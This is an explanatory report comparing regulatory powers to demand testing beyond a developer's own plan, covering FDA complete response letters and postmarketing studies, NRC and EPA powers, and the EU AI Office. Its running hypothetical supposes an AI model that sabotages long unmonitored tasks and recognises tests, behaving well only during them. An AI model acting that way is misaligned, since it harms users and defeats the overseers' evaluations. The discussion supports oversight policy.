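# Regulatory powers to order additional testing beyond a developer's own evaluation plan

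## What it means to order a test the developer did not plan

In most regulated industries, the company that makes a product also tests it. A drug company runs the trials of its own drug, a chemical manufacturer studies the toxicity of its own solvent, and an AI company tests its own model before release. The company usually also chooses the tests, methods and pass marks, which together form its evaluation plan. Some regulators have the legal power to demand evidence that the plan leaves out. Some of these powers get the regulator little more than copies of documents the company already has, while stronger ones let it run its own experiments on the product.

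Three regulators appear throughout. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States and monitors those medicines afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors and the use of nuclear materials. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It has held enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

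### Why the choice of tests matters

Test results can mislead people even when every statement in them is true, and drug law allows for this. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, lists the grounds on which the FDA may refuse a drug. They include an untrue statement of a material fact, the unexplained absence of a report on a study the company sponsored, and a result showing that the drug is unsafe. The FDA may also refuse a drug if the company's studies "do not include adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. A company can therefore report all its results honestly, and have good results, but still be refused because it did not run the tests needed to show whether the drug is safe.

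Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model. It has carefully tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons and whether it can break into computer networks, and has reported the results accurately. It has not tested whether the model sabotages its work during long, unmonitored tasks, for instance by inserting a flaw into software during a nine-hour overnight rewrite. Someone who reads the company's safety report learns nothing about sabotage and may well take the omission as reassurance.

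European law leaves the first choice of tests with the developer, so somebody else has to notice what is missing. The AI Act calls the most capable general models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes their developers responsible for evaluating them, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's text of *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, adds that developers should do this in particular before they first put the model on the market, and that they can use either internal or independent external testing. Their choice of tests has some limits, because Article 55 calls for protocols that reflect the state of the art, and developers have to show compliance through an approved code of practice, a European standard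 or some other adequate means.

A developer's evaluation plan may omit a test for ordinary reasons. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to the limits of what developers can foresee about their own systems, groupthink, and pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A company also has little reason to pay for a test that can only bring bad news. Bringing in a verifier, an outside body that checks the developer's safety claims and gives an opinion on them, does not automatically help. Brundage and colleagues observe that when outside assessors work with non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They recommend that auditors define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company has already picked.

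It seems reasonable to let the developer write the first draft of the plan, because the people who built a product generally know best where it is likely to break, and an outsider can easily order an expensive test that produces no useful information. But these seem like weak reasons to stop anyone else from adding to the plan.

### Five powers

The powers differ in whether they obtain existing evidence or create new evidence, who designs the test, who runs it and pays for it, and what happens if the developer declines. A trigger is the legal or factual condition that a regulator must meet before it may use a power.

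An information request is a formal demand for documents, data or answers. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, or for "any additional information" needed to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Under *Article 101*, a developer that does not comply with a request, or that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

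Nuclear regulators have a similar tool, the request for additional information (RAI), a written question sent to a licence applicant during a safety review. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes RAIs as necessary when the information is not in the application or other correspondence on file and NRC staff cannot reasonably infer it. Under the NRC's *§ 2.108 Denial of application for failure to supply information*, the agency may deny the application if the applicant does not respond within 30 days or another period set in the request. The NRC can also question companies that already hold a licence. Under its newer Part 53 rules for reactors, eCFR's *§ 53.1580 Information requests* requires them to answer in sworn written statements, which the NRC uses to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Unless it is only checking compliance with existing licence terms,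 the NRC must first explain why the possible safety significance justifies the burden.

If the AI company in the example received an information request, it would hand over its reports on biological weapons and hacking, the raw logs behind them, and perhaps the notes of the meeting at which staff decided not to test for sabotage. It could truthfully answer that it has no results on sabotage. A more specific request might require the company to explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and its staff would then have to write something new, perhaps after searching records of long tasks the model has already done in-house. The wording of Article 91 does not make clear whether "any additional information" extends to an experiment nobody has run. The structure of the Act suggests that it does not, since the AI Office has a separate power to test a model where information requests prove insufficient.

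A conditional refusal is a decision not to approve a product until the company fills stated gaps in the evidence. The FDA does this through a complete response letter, in which it explains why it will not approve the drug in its present form and, when possible, recommends how to fix the problems. These recommendations are not orders. Under the eCFR text, the company may do the work and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. The company designs, runs and pays for any new study. It can legally decline to do the work, but then it cannot sell the drug.

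The AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a law required approval, and the regulator told a company that its application lacked evidence on sabotage. The company would weigh the cost of a test against the value of the market. It would be tempted to run the cheapest test that might satisfy the regulator, which could refuse again if the evidence was too weak. If the law covered only sales, a company willing to use the model only internally could withdraw its application and never run the test.

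A test order is a binding instruction to carry out a named test or study. The plainest version in US law is section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code. Under one of its triggers, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must require testing when a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", existing information is insufficient to determine its effects, and testing is necessary to fill the gap. The order must identify the chemical, specify the protocols and methods, and, for existing chemicals, set a deadline. When choosing protocols, the EPA must consider their relative costs and whether laboratories and staff are likely to be available. The companies that make or process the chemical conduct the tests. With the EPA's permission, they can nominate one company or a qualified third party to test on their behalf. A company that the EPA exempts because someone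 else is producing the same data must pay a fair share of the cost.

A comparable order would require the test missing from the AI company's plan. The regulator might specify two hundred software tasks of at least eight hours each, with planted opportunities for the model to damage the work unnoticed, and a report due in sixty days. The company would have to run the tasks, and the regulator would get a sabotage result from a method the company did not choose. But the company's own staff would still conduct the test, and the regulator would need to know enough about sabotage to write a useful protocol.

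A study required after approval, which the FDA calls a postmarketing requirement, works much like a test order, except that the product is already allowed on the market. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), the agency can impose one at approval, or later if new safety information appears, without the company's agreement. The study must be meant to assess a known serious risk or signals of one, or to identify an unexpected serious risk that the available data suggest is possible. Companies can discuss the design, but the FDA holds that its power to require a study includes the power to describe how the company should do it and in which patients. The company pays for the study, and if it fails to meet the requirements without good cause, it faces fines and can lose the right to ship the drug.

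Under this power, the AI company would release the model and then measure, by fixed dates, how often it sabotages long tasks in real use. This could produce better evidence than any pre-release test, because customers give a model far more varied work than a test team can invent. It would also expose those customers to the risk of sabotage during the measurement.

In a regulator-run evaluation, the regulator or an expert it appoints tests the developer's product. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives the AI Office this power over general-purpose AI models. The developer must provide access, which under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) may extend to everything the company's own employees can reach. Article 92 does not require the developer to pay for the test, but a developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that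 ignores an information request. In the example, the AI Office's testers could build the long tasks themselves and watch what the model did, without having to follow the company's evaluation plan. How much they learned would depend on their skill, and they would start out knowing less about the model than the people who trained it.

| Power | Existing or new evidence? | Who designs the test? | Who runs it and pays? | What follows if the developer declines? |
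|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Mostly existing; sometimes new analysis | Usually there is no test | Developer gathers the material at its own cost | A fine, or denial of a pending application |
| Conditional refusal | New, if the developer still wants approval | Developer, with the regulator's list of gaps in hand | Developer | No approval, so no sale |
| Test order | New | Regulator | Developer, sometimes sharing the cost with competitors | Breach of a binding legal duty |
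| Study required after approval | New | Developer and regulator in discussion; the regulator can insist | Developer | Fines, and possibly a bar on sale |
| Regulator-run evaluation | New | Regulator or its experts | Regulator or its experts; developer provides access | A fine for refusing access |

Regulators can combine these powers. If an information request turns up no sabotage results, it establishes that the gap exists and gives the regulator grounds to go further. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) interprets the AI Office's powers as a similar sequence, from requesting documents to evaluating the model to demanding that the developer change or withdraw it.

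### The default rule

How much a missing test matters also depends on what happens if nobody does anything.

If a product needs approval, inaction keeps it off the market. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the Social Security Administration's copy of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The FDA can refuse approval for insufficient information, so it does not have to prove that an untested drug is dangerous. If a company takes no action for a year after a complete response letter and has not asked for more time, the FDA may treat this as a request to withdraw the application.

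Once the drug is on sale, it stays on sale by default. To withdraw an approval on safety grounds under the same statute, the government must give notice, offer the company a hearing and make a finding, for example that the data show the drug to be unsafe. The government can rarely make such a finding about a question nobody has studied, which is a large part of why a separate power to require studies after approval is useful.

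A product that needs no approval stays on sale until someone acts. For a chemical already in commerce, an order under section 4 obliges its makers to test it but does not by itself stop them from selling it. General-purpose AI models in the EU are in a similar position. The developer has a legal duty to evaluate the model but does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree that the evaluation was good enough. If the AI Office suspects a gap, it has to ask questions or run tests. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The same article allows it, where necessary and appropriate, to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

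One qualification is that the European Commission's implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds at first sight that the developer has infringed the Act. Even then, the Commission has to act first, and an unanswered question is not enough to justify the measures.

The two defaults give a company that never tested for sabotage different incentives. Under an approval rule, it cannot sell the model until it runs the test, so it has a reason to hurry. Under the EU's rule, it can earn money from the model without running the test, while the people who rely on the model's work bear the risk until the AI Office intervenes.

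## Refusing approval until a study is done: the FDA's complete response letters

The FDA seldom has to order a company to run a trial before approval, because it can decline to approve the drug, tell the company what is missing, and wait. Since 2008 it has done this through the complete response letter, which replaced the older "approvable" and "not approvable" letters. The FDA announced the change in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008), published in the Federal Register. The letter comes at the end of a review in which the FDA has several earlier chances to ask for more evidence.

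### From filing to refusal

Under the eCFR, a drug application first goes through a filing review, in which the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough for a full review. The agency may refuse to file an application that, on its face, lacks information the law requires. A company that disagrees can ask for an informal meeting and then insist on a full review, which is called filing "over protest".

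The FDA refuses few applications at the filing stage, mostly for scientific reasons. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues worked at the FDA and could read letters that the public could not. Their paper, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), reports that the agency refused to file 98 (4%) of the 2,475 applications that companies submitted between 2008 and 2017, and sent 103 letters about them. About 85% of the reasons it gave were scientific, and the rest concerned legal matters or how the company had organised its paperwork. The FDA cited deficient evidence that the drug works in 46 letters and deficient evidence on safety in 38.

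In 27 of the 103 letters, the FDA cited advice or concerns it had raised before the company applied and that the company had not acted on, most often about clinical trial design. These companies had kept to their own evaluation plans, and within two months of applying they learned that the FDA would not review their applications. By July 2019, companies had resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, and the FDA had approved 38 of those. Another 37 had made no progress a median of about six years after the first letter. Four companies filed over protest and none won approval, though four cases are too few to show much about whether protesting works.

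If the FDA files the application, it has 180 days for the first review cycle. The company and the agency can agree to change this period, and a major addition to the application can extend it. During the review, staff are supposed to tell the company promptly about easily correctable problems and any need for more data, so that it can respond before the cycle ends. For drugs with new active ingredients, the company can also ask for a progress meeting after about 90 days. These exchanges are the drug review equivalent of an information request, and they mostly deal with smaller matters. The FDA ordinarily saves major scientific issues for the complete response letter, because its managers have to consider the whole application before they take a position. A company may therefore not hear formally that the agency wants another trial until the end of the review.

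Sections 314.110 and 314.125 of the drug regulations matter most at that point. Section 314.125 lists the grounds for refusal, including the grounds on inadequate safety testing described earlier. The ground most likely to lead to a new trial is a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect. That evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies, in which researchers must, among other things, state their objectives and methods of analysis and make a valid comparison with a control group.

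Under section 314.110, the FDA's letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified, and it recommends actions that the company "might take". If the application's data are plainly inadequate, the FDA can send the letter without first inspecting factories or reviewing the proposed label. This saves effort, but the company can then fix everything on the list and still meet new objections in the next round.

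The company must resubmit, withdraw or ask for a hearing, but the rule does not oblige it to run the recommended study. A resubmission has to address all the deficiencies, and it starts a new review of two months if it is minor or six if it is substantial. A company that withdraws can apply again later. If the company asks for a hearing, the FDA has 60 days, unless the two sides agree on a different period, to approve the drug or to refuse it and offer a hearing on whether the grounds for refusal exist. The FDA formally refuses an application only if the company asks for a hearing. Until the company takes one of the three steps, its application technically stays open, and the rules treat the company as having agreed to extend the review.

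A parallel rule covers biologics, which are medicines derived from living things (antibodies and cell therapies, for example). That rule mentions only resubmission and withdrawal, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), a guide by a vendor of AI services to drug companies.

### How often the FDA refuses, and what it asks for

In a 2014 paper in the medical journal JAMA, FDA researchers examined 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients, first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them (50%) at first submission and 222 (73.5%) eventually. For the 71 approved after more than one attempt, the median delay was 435 days after the first unsuccessful submission.

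Most of the failures concerned clinical evidence. In IntuitionLabs' summary of the same research, 32% of the 151 first-time failures involved deficiencies in the evidence of effectiveness, 26% in safety, and 27% in both, which leaves 15% for manufacturing or labelling alone. In 24 cases, the FDA was uncertain whether the company had picked the right dose. In 20 cases, the trial measured an outcome that did not adequately reflect a meaningful benefit to patients, and in 20 the drug did poorly against standard treatment. Other companies had results that were inconsistent across outcomes, trials or sites. Companies choose the dose and outcome measure when they write their evaluation plans, and the researchers considered several of these failures preventable.

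Safety deficiencies were about equally common among drugs that the FDA approved late (52%) and those it never approved (54%). Effectiveness deficiencies were much more common among the drugs it never approved (76% versus 39%), probably because some of them did not work and would not have been approved even after a better trial. A company may also abandon a drug because the trial would cost more than the market is worth, and then nobody finds out whether the drug works.

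First-time refusals may have become less common since then. IntuitionLabs cites FDA figures showing that 46 of the 55 novel drugs approved in 2023 (84%) were approved in the first review cycle. In the older data, the share was 151 of 222 (68%). Neither figure includes drugs that the FDA refused and companies then abandoned, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the agency refuses drugs overall.

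The best count of how often the FDA asks for a new trial comes from a 2015 study that Peter Lurie led while he was an associate commissioner at the agency (CSPI, *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency*). Lurie now runs CSPI, a consumer advocacy group. The study compared 61 complete response letters with what the companies told the public. In 32 of the letters, the FDA called for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness. Only 19 of those 32 requests had a matching statement in a company press release (Pharmacy Times, 2025). Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and one press release mentioned this. The press releases reflected 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given, about 14% (Josh Morrison, *An Incomplete Response*, guest column in Life Science Leader).

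A company could receive a demand for a new trial but announce only that the FDA had "questions", leaving patients and investors with little idea how far the drug was from approval. Refuse-to-file letters were even less visible, since companies disclosed only 16 of the 103 that Chahal and colleagues examined.

### Publishing the letters

Until recently the FDA published complete response letters only for drugs it had gone on to approve. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of these letters at once. Two months later it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly after sending them. By 13 August 2026 the FDA's database held 458 records, according to a count IntuitionLabs took from the agency's API.

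The first batch gives a quite different impression of why the FDA refuses drugs. The *CRL Dashboard*, an outside project whose reviewer read every document in the batch, found 284 complete response letters. IntuitionLabs reports the dashboard's figures: 58% of the letters raised concerns about factory inspections, 43% about product quality and only 28%, or 79 letters, about clinical evidence. The share that required a new trial is probably lower still, because not every clinical concern calls for one.

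The first batch of letters probably understates how often the FDA now asks for new trials. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, points out that all the letters concerned drugs the agency later approved. A company can repair a factory, but a drug that needs another large trial is more likely to be abandoned, and its letter would then be missing from the batch. The JAMA figures fit this explanation, because deficiencies in effectiveness were half as common among drugs that eventually succeeded as among those that never did. The two samples also differ in age and in the kinds of drug they cover. Lurie's older and smaller sample is still the better guide to how often the FDA demands a new trial.

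In April 2026 the FDA paused its prompt release of complete response letters after the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug manufacturer. The agency confirmed the pause in July and resumed publishing days later, according to Life Science Leader. The FDA Group reports that Covington objected to the FDA disclosing confidential commercial information without giving companies a chance to propose redactions, and that the agency had asked Congress for additional authority to release the letters. The lawyer Eva Temkin told a conference in June that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations, according to *Expert*, a publication of the regulatory professionals' society RAPS.

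The FDA responded by planning a new rule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, reports that the agency aimed to propose it in October 2026, and that agencies often miss such dates. The rule would end the presumption that the existence of a drug application is confidential, but the FDA would still redact trade secrets and private information. On 12 November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported an apparent second pause in publishing the letters. Any pause was brief or partial, because Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, found two letters from mid-November on the FDA's website by 2 December.

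Publishing the letters is difficult partly for practical reasons. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, considered it but decided against it, later explaining that redacting the letters would have taken too many staff. RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* describes an argument in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* that the agency could do more to improve disclosure.

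Publishing a complete response letter lets outsiders compare the company's account with the regulator's, though it does not change what the company has to do to get its drug approved. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites the 2015 research in support of disclosure and warns that selective announcements can mislead patients and investors. Hobbs advises companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon read the letter itself. Other developers can also learn which gaps led to a refusal before they design their own trials.

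### A refusal and its result: deramiocel

In one of the 89 letters, the FDA refused to approve deramiocel for lack of clinical evidence, and its maker, Capricor Therapeutics, came back with a larger trial. Deramiocel is a cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Capricor applied for approval at the end of December 2024. According to the FDA's timeline of the application, the evidence came from HOPE-2, a placebo-controlled phase 2 trial that stopped enrolling patients early, and from interim results of an extension study in which patients knew they were getting the drug.

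In a complete response letter sent on 9 July 2025, the FDA told Capricor that the two studies did not provide evidence of effectiveness and asked for more data. Capricor had already designed a suitable trial and was running and paying for it. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Capricor's DMD cell therapy, asks for more data* reports that the company expected results in the third quarter of 2025 from this double-blind, placebo-controlled phase 3 trial of 104 patients. The refusal mattered because it stopped Capricor from selling deramiocel based on the weaker studies before the better one was finished.

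Capricor met FDA officials in August 2025 to discuss the letter. It resubmitted its application in late December, but the FDA considered the resubmission incomplete, so Capricor tried again on 20 February 2026. In March the agency resumed its review and set a target date of 22 August (Fierce Biotech, *FDA reconsidering Capricor's snubbed DMD cell therapy after 'lifting' rejection*). A committee of outside advisers then voted against the drug, Capricor sent more data, and the FDA moved the date to 22 November, according to Deo (2026), *Capricor's Deramiocel Gets November 2026 FDA Review Date*. In the second half of November Capricor received a second complete response letter, which Hobbs counts among the two that the FDA had posted by early December.

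Capricor therefore supplied a larger and better-controlled trial, and the FDA refused approval again. Any conditional refusal can end this way, because the FDA promises only to review the new evidence. Such outcomes lead companies to complain that they can never satisfy the agency.

### Does the FDA move the target?

Companies complain that the FDA changes its mind about what evidence it wants after they have spent years collecting it, or that it asks for a trial nobody could realistically run.

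Capricor made the first complaint about its first letter, saying that it had followed the FDA's guidance throughout. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that, on FDA advice, the company had dropped a heart measurement as HOPE-2's main outcome, and that FDA reviewers encouraged it in August 2024 to seek approval for heart disease specifically. The FDA then criticised the trial's heart data. If that account is accurate, Capricor has a reasonable grievance. Fierce Biotech notes that after layoffs and restructuring at the FDA, the officials who gave the advice may not have been the ones who rejected the drug. But the FDA can encourage a company to apply without promising that its evidence will be good enough, and the advisers' later vote suggests that doubts about deramiocel were not confined to a few new officials.

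Summit Therapeutics had a similar dispute with the FDA in November 2026 over ivonescimab, an antibody for lung cancer. Its HARMONi trial compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone in patients whose cancer had progressed after a targeted treatment. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the combination delayed progression or death by more than two months, but that the trial did not initially show that patients lived longer. The FDA decided that the delay alone was not enough for approval. Summit replied that the agency wanted a statistically significant survival benefit, which no approved treatment for these patients has shown.

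Summit's reply is a fair point about consistency, since the FDA let competitors onto the market without that evidence, but it is a weaker argument about whether the evidence is worth having. Patients have an interest in knowing whether a cancer drug lengthens their lives, and poor outcome measures were already a recurring reason for refusal in the JAMA study. Hobbs also doubts that the letters came as a surprise, and argues that the FDA's warnings are usually "sitting in plain sight". The 27 refuse-to-file letters sent after companies did not follow the FDA's advice support this, although they record the FDA's side of each disagreement.

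Under the eCFR text, the FDA must use its scientific judgement to decide what kind and quantity of data each drug needs. The agency can therefore ask for a test that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, which a fixed checklist would not allow. However, a company cannot tell in advance from the regulations whether one trial or two will be enough, or which outcome the FDA will accept.

Running another trial is harder for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients. Saol Therapeutics' SL1009, a treatment for a rare inherited metabolic disorder, is one example. If nobody can run the trial the FDA demands, the refusal is in effect permanent, even if the FDA never describes it that way. The FDA can waive a ground for refusal, and for life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses it can weigh the remaining uncertainty against the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives.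 A company can also take the dispute to senior officials, ask them to bring in outside experts, or request a hearing. None of these provisions requires the FDA to show, before it sends the letter, that the study it recommends is affordable or practical. Capricor completed the larger trial of deramiocel, so feasibility was not the obstacle in that case.

### Agreeing on the trial in advance

A company's main protection against changing FDA requirements is to settle the trial's design before it begins. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows this through a procedure the FDA calls a special protocol assessment. The company submits the protocol for a trial it intends to rely on for approval, including the number of patients, the main outcome and the planned analysis. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days. If both sides agree, they put the agreement in writing, and it then binds FDA reviewers.

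This reverses the usual order. The regulator comments on the evaluation plan while it is still easy to change, and a company that dislikes the answer can give up before paying for the trial. Had Summit sought such an agreement with delayed progression as the main outcome, the FDA could have said before the trial began that it would also need to see longer survival.

The agreement covers only the trial's design, so a company can follow the protocol exactly and still fail. It protects the company only if the trial goes as planned, and might not have helped with HOPE-2, where enrolment ended early. The FDA can also withdraw from the agreement if, after the trial has begun, it identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. In 2013 it withdrew from an agreement with the drug company Amarin on a trial of Vascepa, a medicine made from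 fish oil. The trial had already finished and had succeeded in lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but by then studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks.

Amarin had good reason to be upset, but the FDA also had good reason not to approve a use of the drug based on a measurement it no longer trusted. The same conflict would arise in AI testing. Suppose the AI company from the earlier example agreed with a regulator that two hundred long software tasks would be the test for sabotage, and researchers then discovered that the model could recognise those tasks as tests and behaved well only during them. A good score would no longer be reassuring, and the regulator would need to be able to ask for a different test. Methods for testing AI models change much faster than drug trial methods, so a regulator would probably have to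 use that exception more often. It would therefore make sense for each agreement to cover a single model and expire quickly.

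## Ordering studies after approval: the FDA's postmarketing requirements

Some risks come to light only after a drug is approved, when the FDA can no longer withhold approval. A trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in twenty thousand, and a two-year trial cannot show what a drug does over twenty years. Before 2007 the FDA mostly had to ask companies to study such questions after approval, and many of those studies were never done, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). Congress then added section 505(o)(3) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the agency order them. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments Legislative Background* dates the power from 25 March 2008.

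### What the FDA has to find first

An order under section 505(o)(3) must concern a known serious risk of the drug, signals of a serious risk, or an unexpected serious risk that the available data suggest is possible. The FDA does not need to show that the drug has harmed anyone, and it can rely on what it knows about related drugs. For example, liver damage from one drug may justify a study of chemically similar drugs.

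Once the drug is on sale, the FDA can order a study only if it has new safety information, meaning data about a serious risk that it did not have before. The FDA interprets this to include evidence that a known risk is more common or more severe than it had thought. Its letter to the company must describe the new information.

Before ordering any study, the FDA must also find that reports of side effects and its surveillance system for drugs on the market will not be sufficient. Before ordering a clinical trial, it must find that a less demanding study, such as an animal experiment, laboratory work or a comparison of medical records, will not be sufficient. An investigation counts as a clinical trial if the investigator decides who receives the drug.

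Suppose the FDA suspects that a new arthritis drug damages the liver. Doctors' reports might describe forty patients with liver failure without showing how many would have had it anyway. A comparison of insurance records for patients on the new drug and an older one could answer that, unless doctors were giving the new drug mainly to sicker patients. In that case, the FDA could justify a trial that assigns patients to one drug or the other at random. (The AI Office's power to evaluate models depends on a similar condition.)

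For a drug under review, the FDA aims to send the company a list of likely requirements about a month before its decision is due. The company proposes a timetable and comments on the design, and the FDA puts the agreed dates in the approval letter. A company that objects can appeal through the agency's ordinary dispute procedure. Matthew Herder, a health law scholar who interviewed FDA officials, told RAPS that requirements tend to be short descriptions of the question the agency wants answered, and often don't specify the type of study.

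### Other studies after approval

A postmarketing commitment is a study that a company agrees in writing to run, although the law does not require it. The FDA uses commitments for questions that do not involve a serious risk, such as how long a drug's benefit lasts.

The FDA also requires some studies under other laws. Under accelerated approval, it lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual. In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug.

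The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires companies to study certain new drugs in children when the label does not adequately cover pediatric use, even if nobody suspects a particular danger. The FDA often lets companies defer these studies, because the drug is ready for adults and the agency wants more safety data from adults before children take part.

### How many studies companies finish

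The FDA counts all these legally required studies as postmarketing requirements, so its totals combine quite different kinds of work. The FDA's latest annual *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, released in April 2026, counts 1,636 requirements that were open on 30 September 2024. The table leaves out 18 requirements for drugs that the FDA approved on animal data because human trials were unethical or impractical. Companies can study those drugs in people only when an emergency arises.

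| Type of requirement | Open | Behind schedule or ended early | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety studies under section 505(o)(3) | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Children's studies | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |

The FDA issued 252 requirements in the 2024 fiscal year, below its average of 299 a year since 2018. Companies fulfilled 156 requirements that year. The agency released them from another 81, replacing 19 with revised requirements and dropping 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the company had withdrawn the drug.

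The FDA reports that 70% of open requirements are on schedule, but more than half of those 1,147 studies had not started, and counted as on schedule because their start dates had not yet passed. The deadlines can be generous. Jerry Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine, points out in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* that the FDA gave the maker of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, nine years to finish its confirmatory trial. The count can also be unfair to companies, because the FDA generally measures them against the original schedule even when it has accepted that they need more time.

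Of the 316 postmarketing requirements that the FDA issued in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024. Another 24% were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 20%. Companies had fulfilled 69% of the 100 voluntary commitments from the same year. This is only weak evidence that asking for studies works as well as ordering them, since the required studies may be harder and include children's studies that companies had permission to postpone.

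Some research is more favourable to companies. According to a July 2026 paper in JAMA Network Open, described in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, companies had completed their requirements and commitments for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. This can be compatible with the FDA's figures, because a study that finishes four years late still counts as complete.

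### Children's studies

Children's studies have the worst record in the table. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) covers all 220 novel drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-two of those drugs came with a total of 137 required children's studies, which the researchers tracked through the FDA's database for at least five years, until the end of 2024.

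At some point 65 of the 137 studies (47%) fell behind schedule. The delayed studies took a mean of 2.2 years longer to complete than the others. Delays were more common for digestive and metabolic drugs (84%) than for nervous system drugs (33%), but did not differ significantly with the children's ages or the type of study. The public records do not include the causes, so some companies may have had good reasons, such as too few eligible children.

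The FDA sent noncompliance letters about nine of the 65 delayed studies (14%). Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The FDA can send these letters only after a company misses the final deadline, not when a study first falls behind. When the paper appeared in October 2025, the law also barred the agency from fining companies over children's studies, and a 2023 bill to remove the exemption had failed.

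Doctors can prescribe a drug to children while a required children's study is unfinished, but they have to guess at the dose or rely on any smaller studies that exist, sometimes for years. Craven (2024), in *Study: Most new drugs subject to PREA requirements have ongoing postmarketing studies*, describes research on drugs approved between 2015 and 2021. It found that 53% of the drugs with required children's studies still had studies in progress after a median of 5.6 years.

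### Penalties

For safety studies under section 505(o)(3), a company breaks the law if it misses a date in the timetable without good cause, and the FDA decides what counts as good cause. The agency can seek a fine of up to $250,000 per violation and up to $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. If the company has not complied within 30 days of being notified, the fine doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. In addition to the ban on shipping the drug, the FDA can declare it misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

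The FDA has hardly used these penalties. In 2017 a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had never fined a company over a postmarketing requirement, and said it first gives companies a chance to correct the problem voluntarily (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). David Clissold, a lawyer quoted in Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later*, said of fines and forced withdrawals over missing studies, "It's never happened."

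The FDA first enforced the 2007 law in 2012, when it told Merck in a formal letter that the diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet were misbranded because safety studies in rodents were 20 months late (Citeline, *Merck's Postmarketing Study Delays Prompt FDA To Unsheathe New Enforcement Power*). In 2019 it sent a warning letter to Lymol Medical, which had not studied the lead content of its sterile talc powder and had ignored a request for an explanation. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Warns Company for Failing to Complete Postmarket Requirement*, calls such warnings rare.

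A fine for a missed drug study is now less certain to survive in court. In 2026 a federal appeals court found an FDA fine on a tobacco seller unconstitutional, and the Justice Department has backed away from defending the tobacco penalties, according to the FDA Law Blog. The drug study fines come from the same subsection of the statute as the penalties challenged in FDLI's *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA*. The ruling concerned tobacco, but a drug company could raise a similar objection.

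### Does the FDA lose its leverage?

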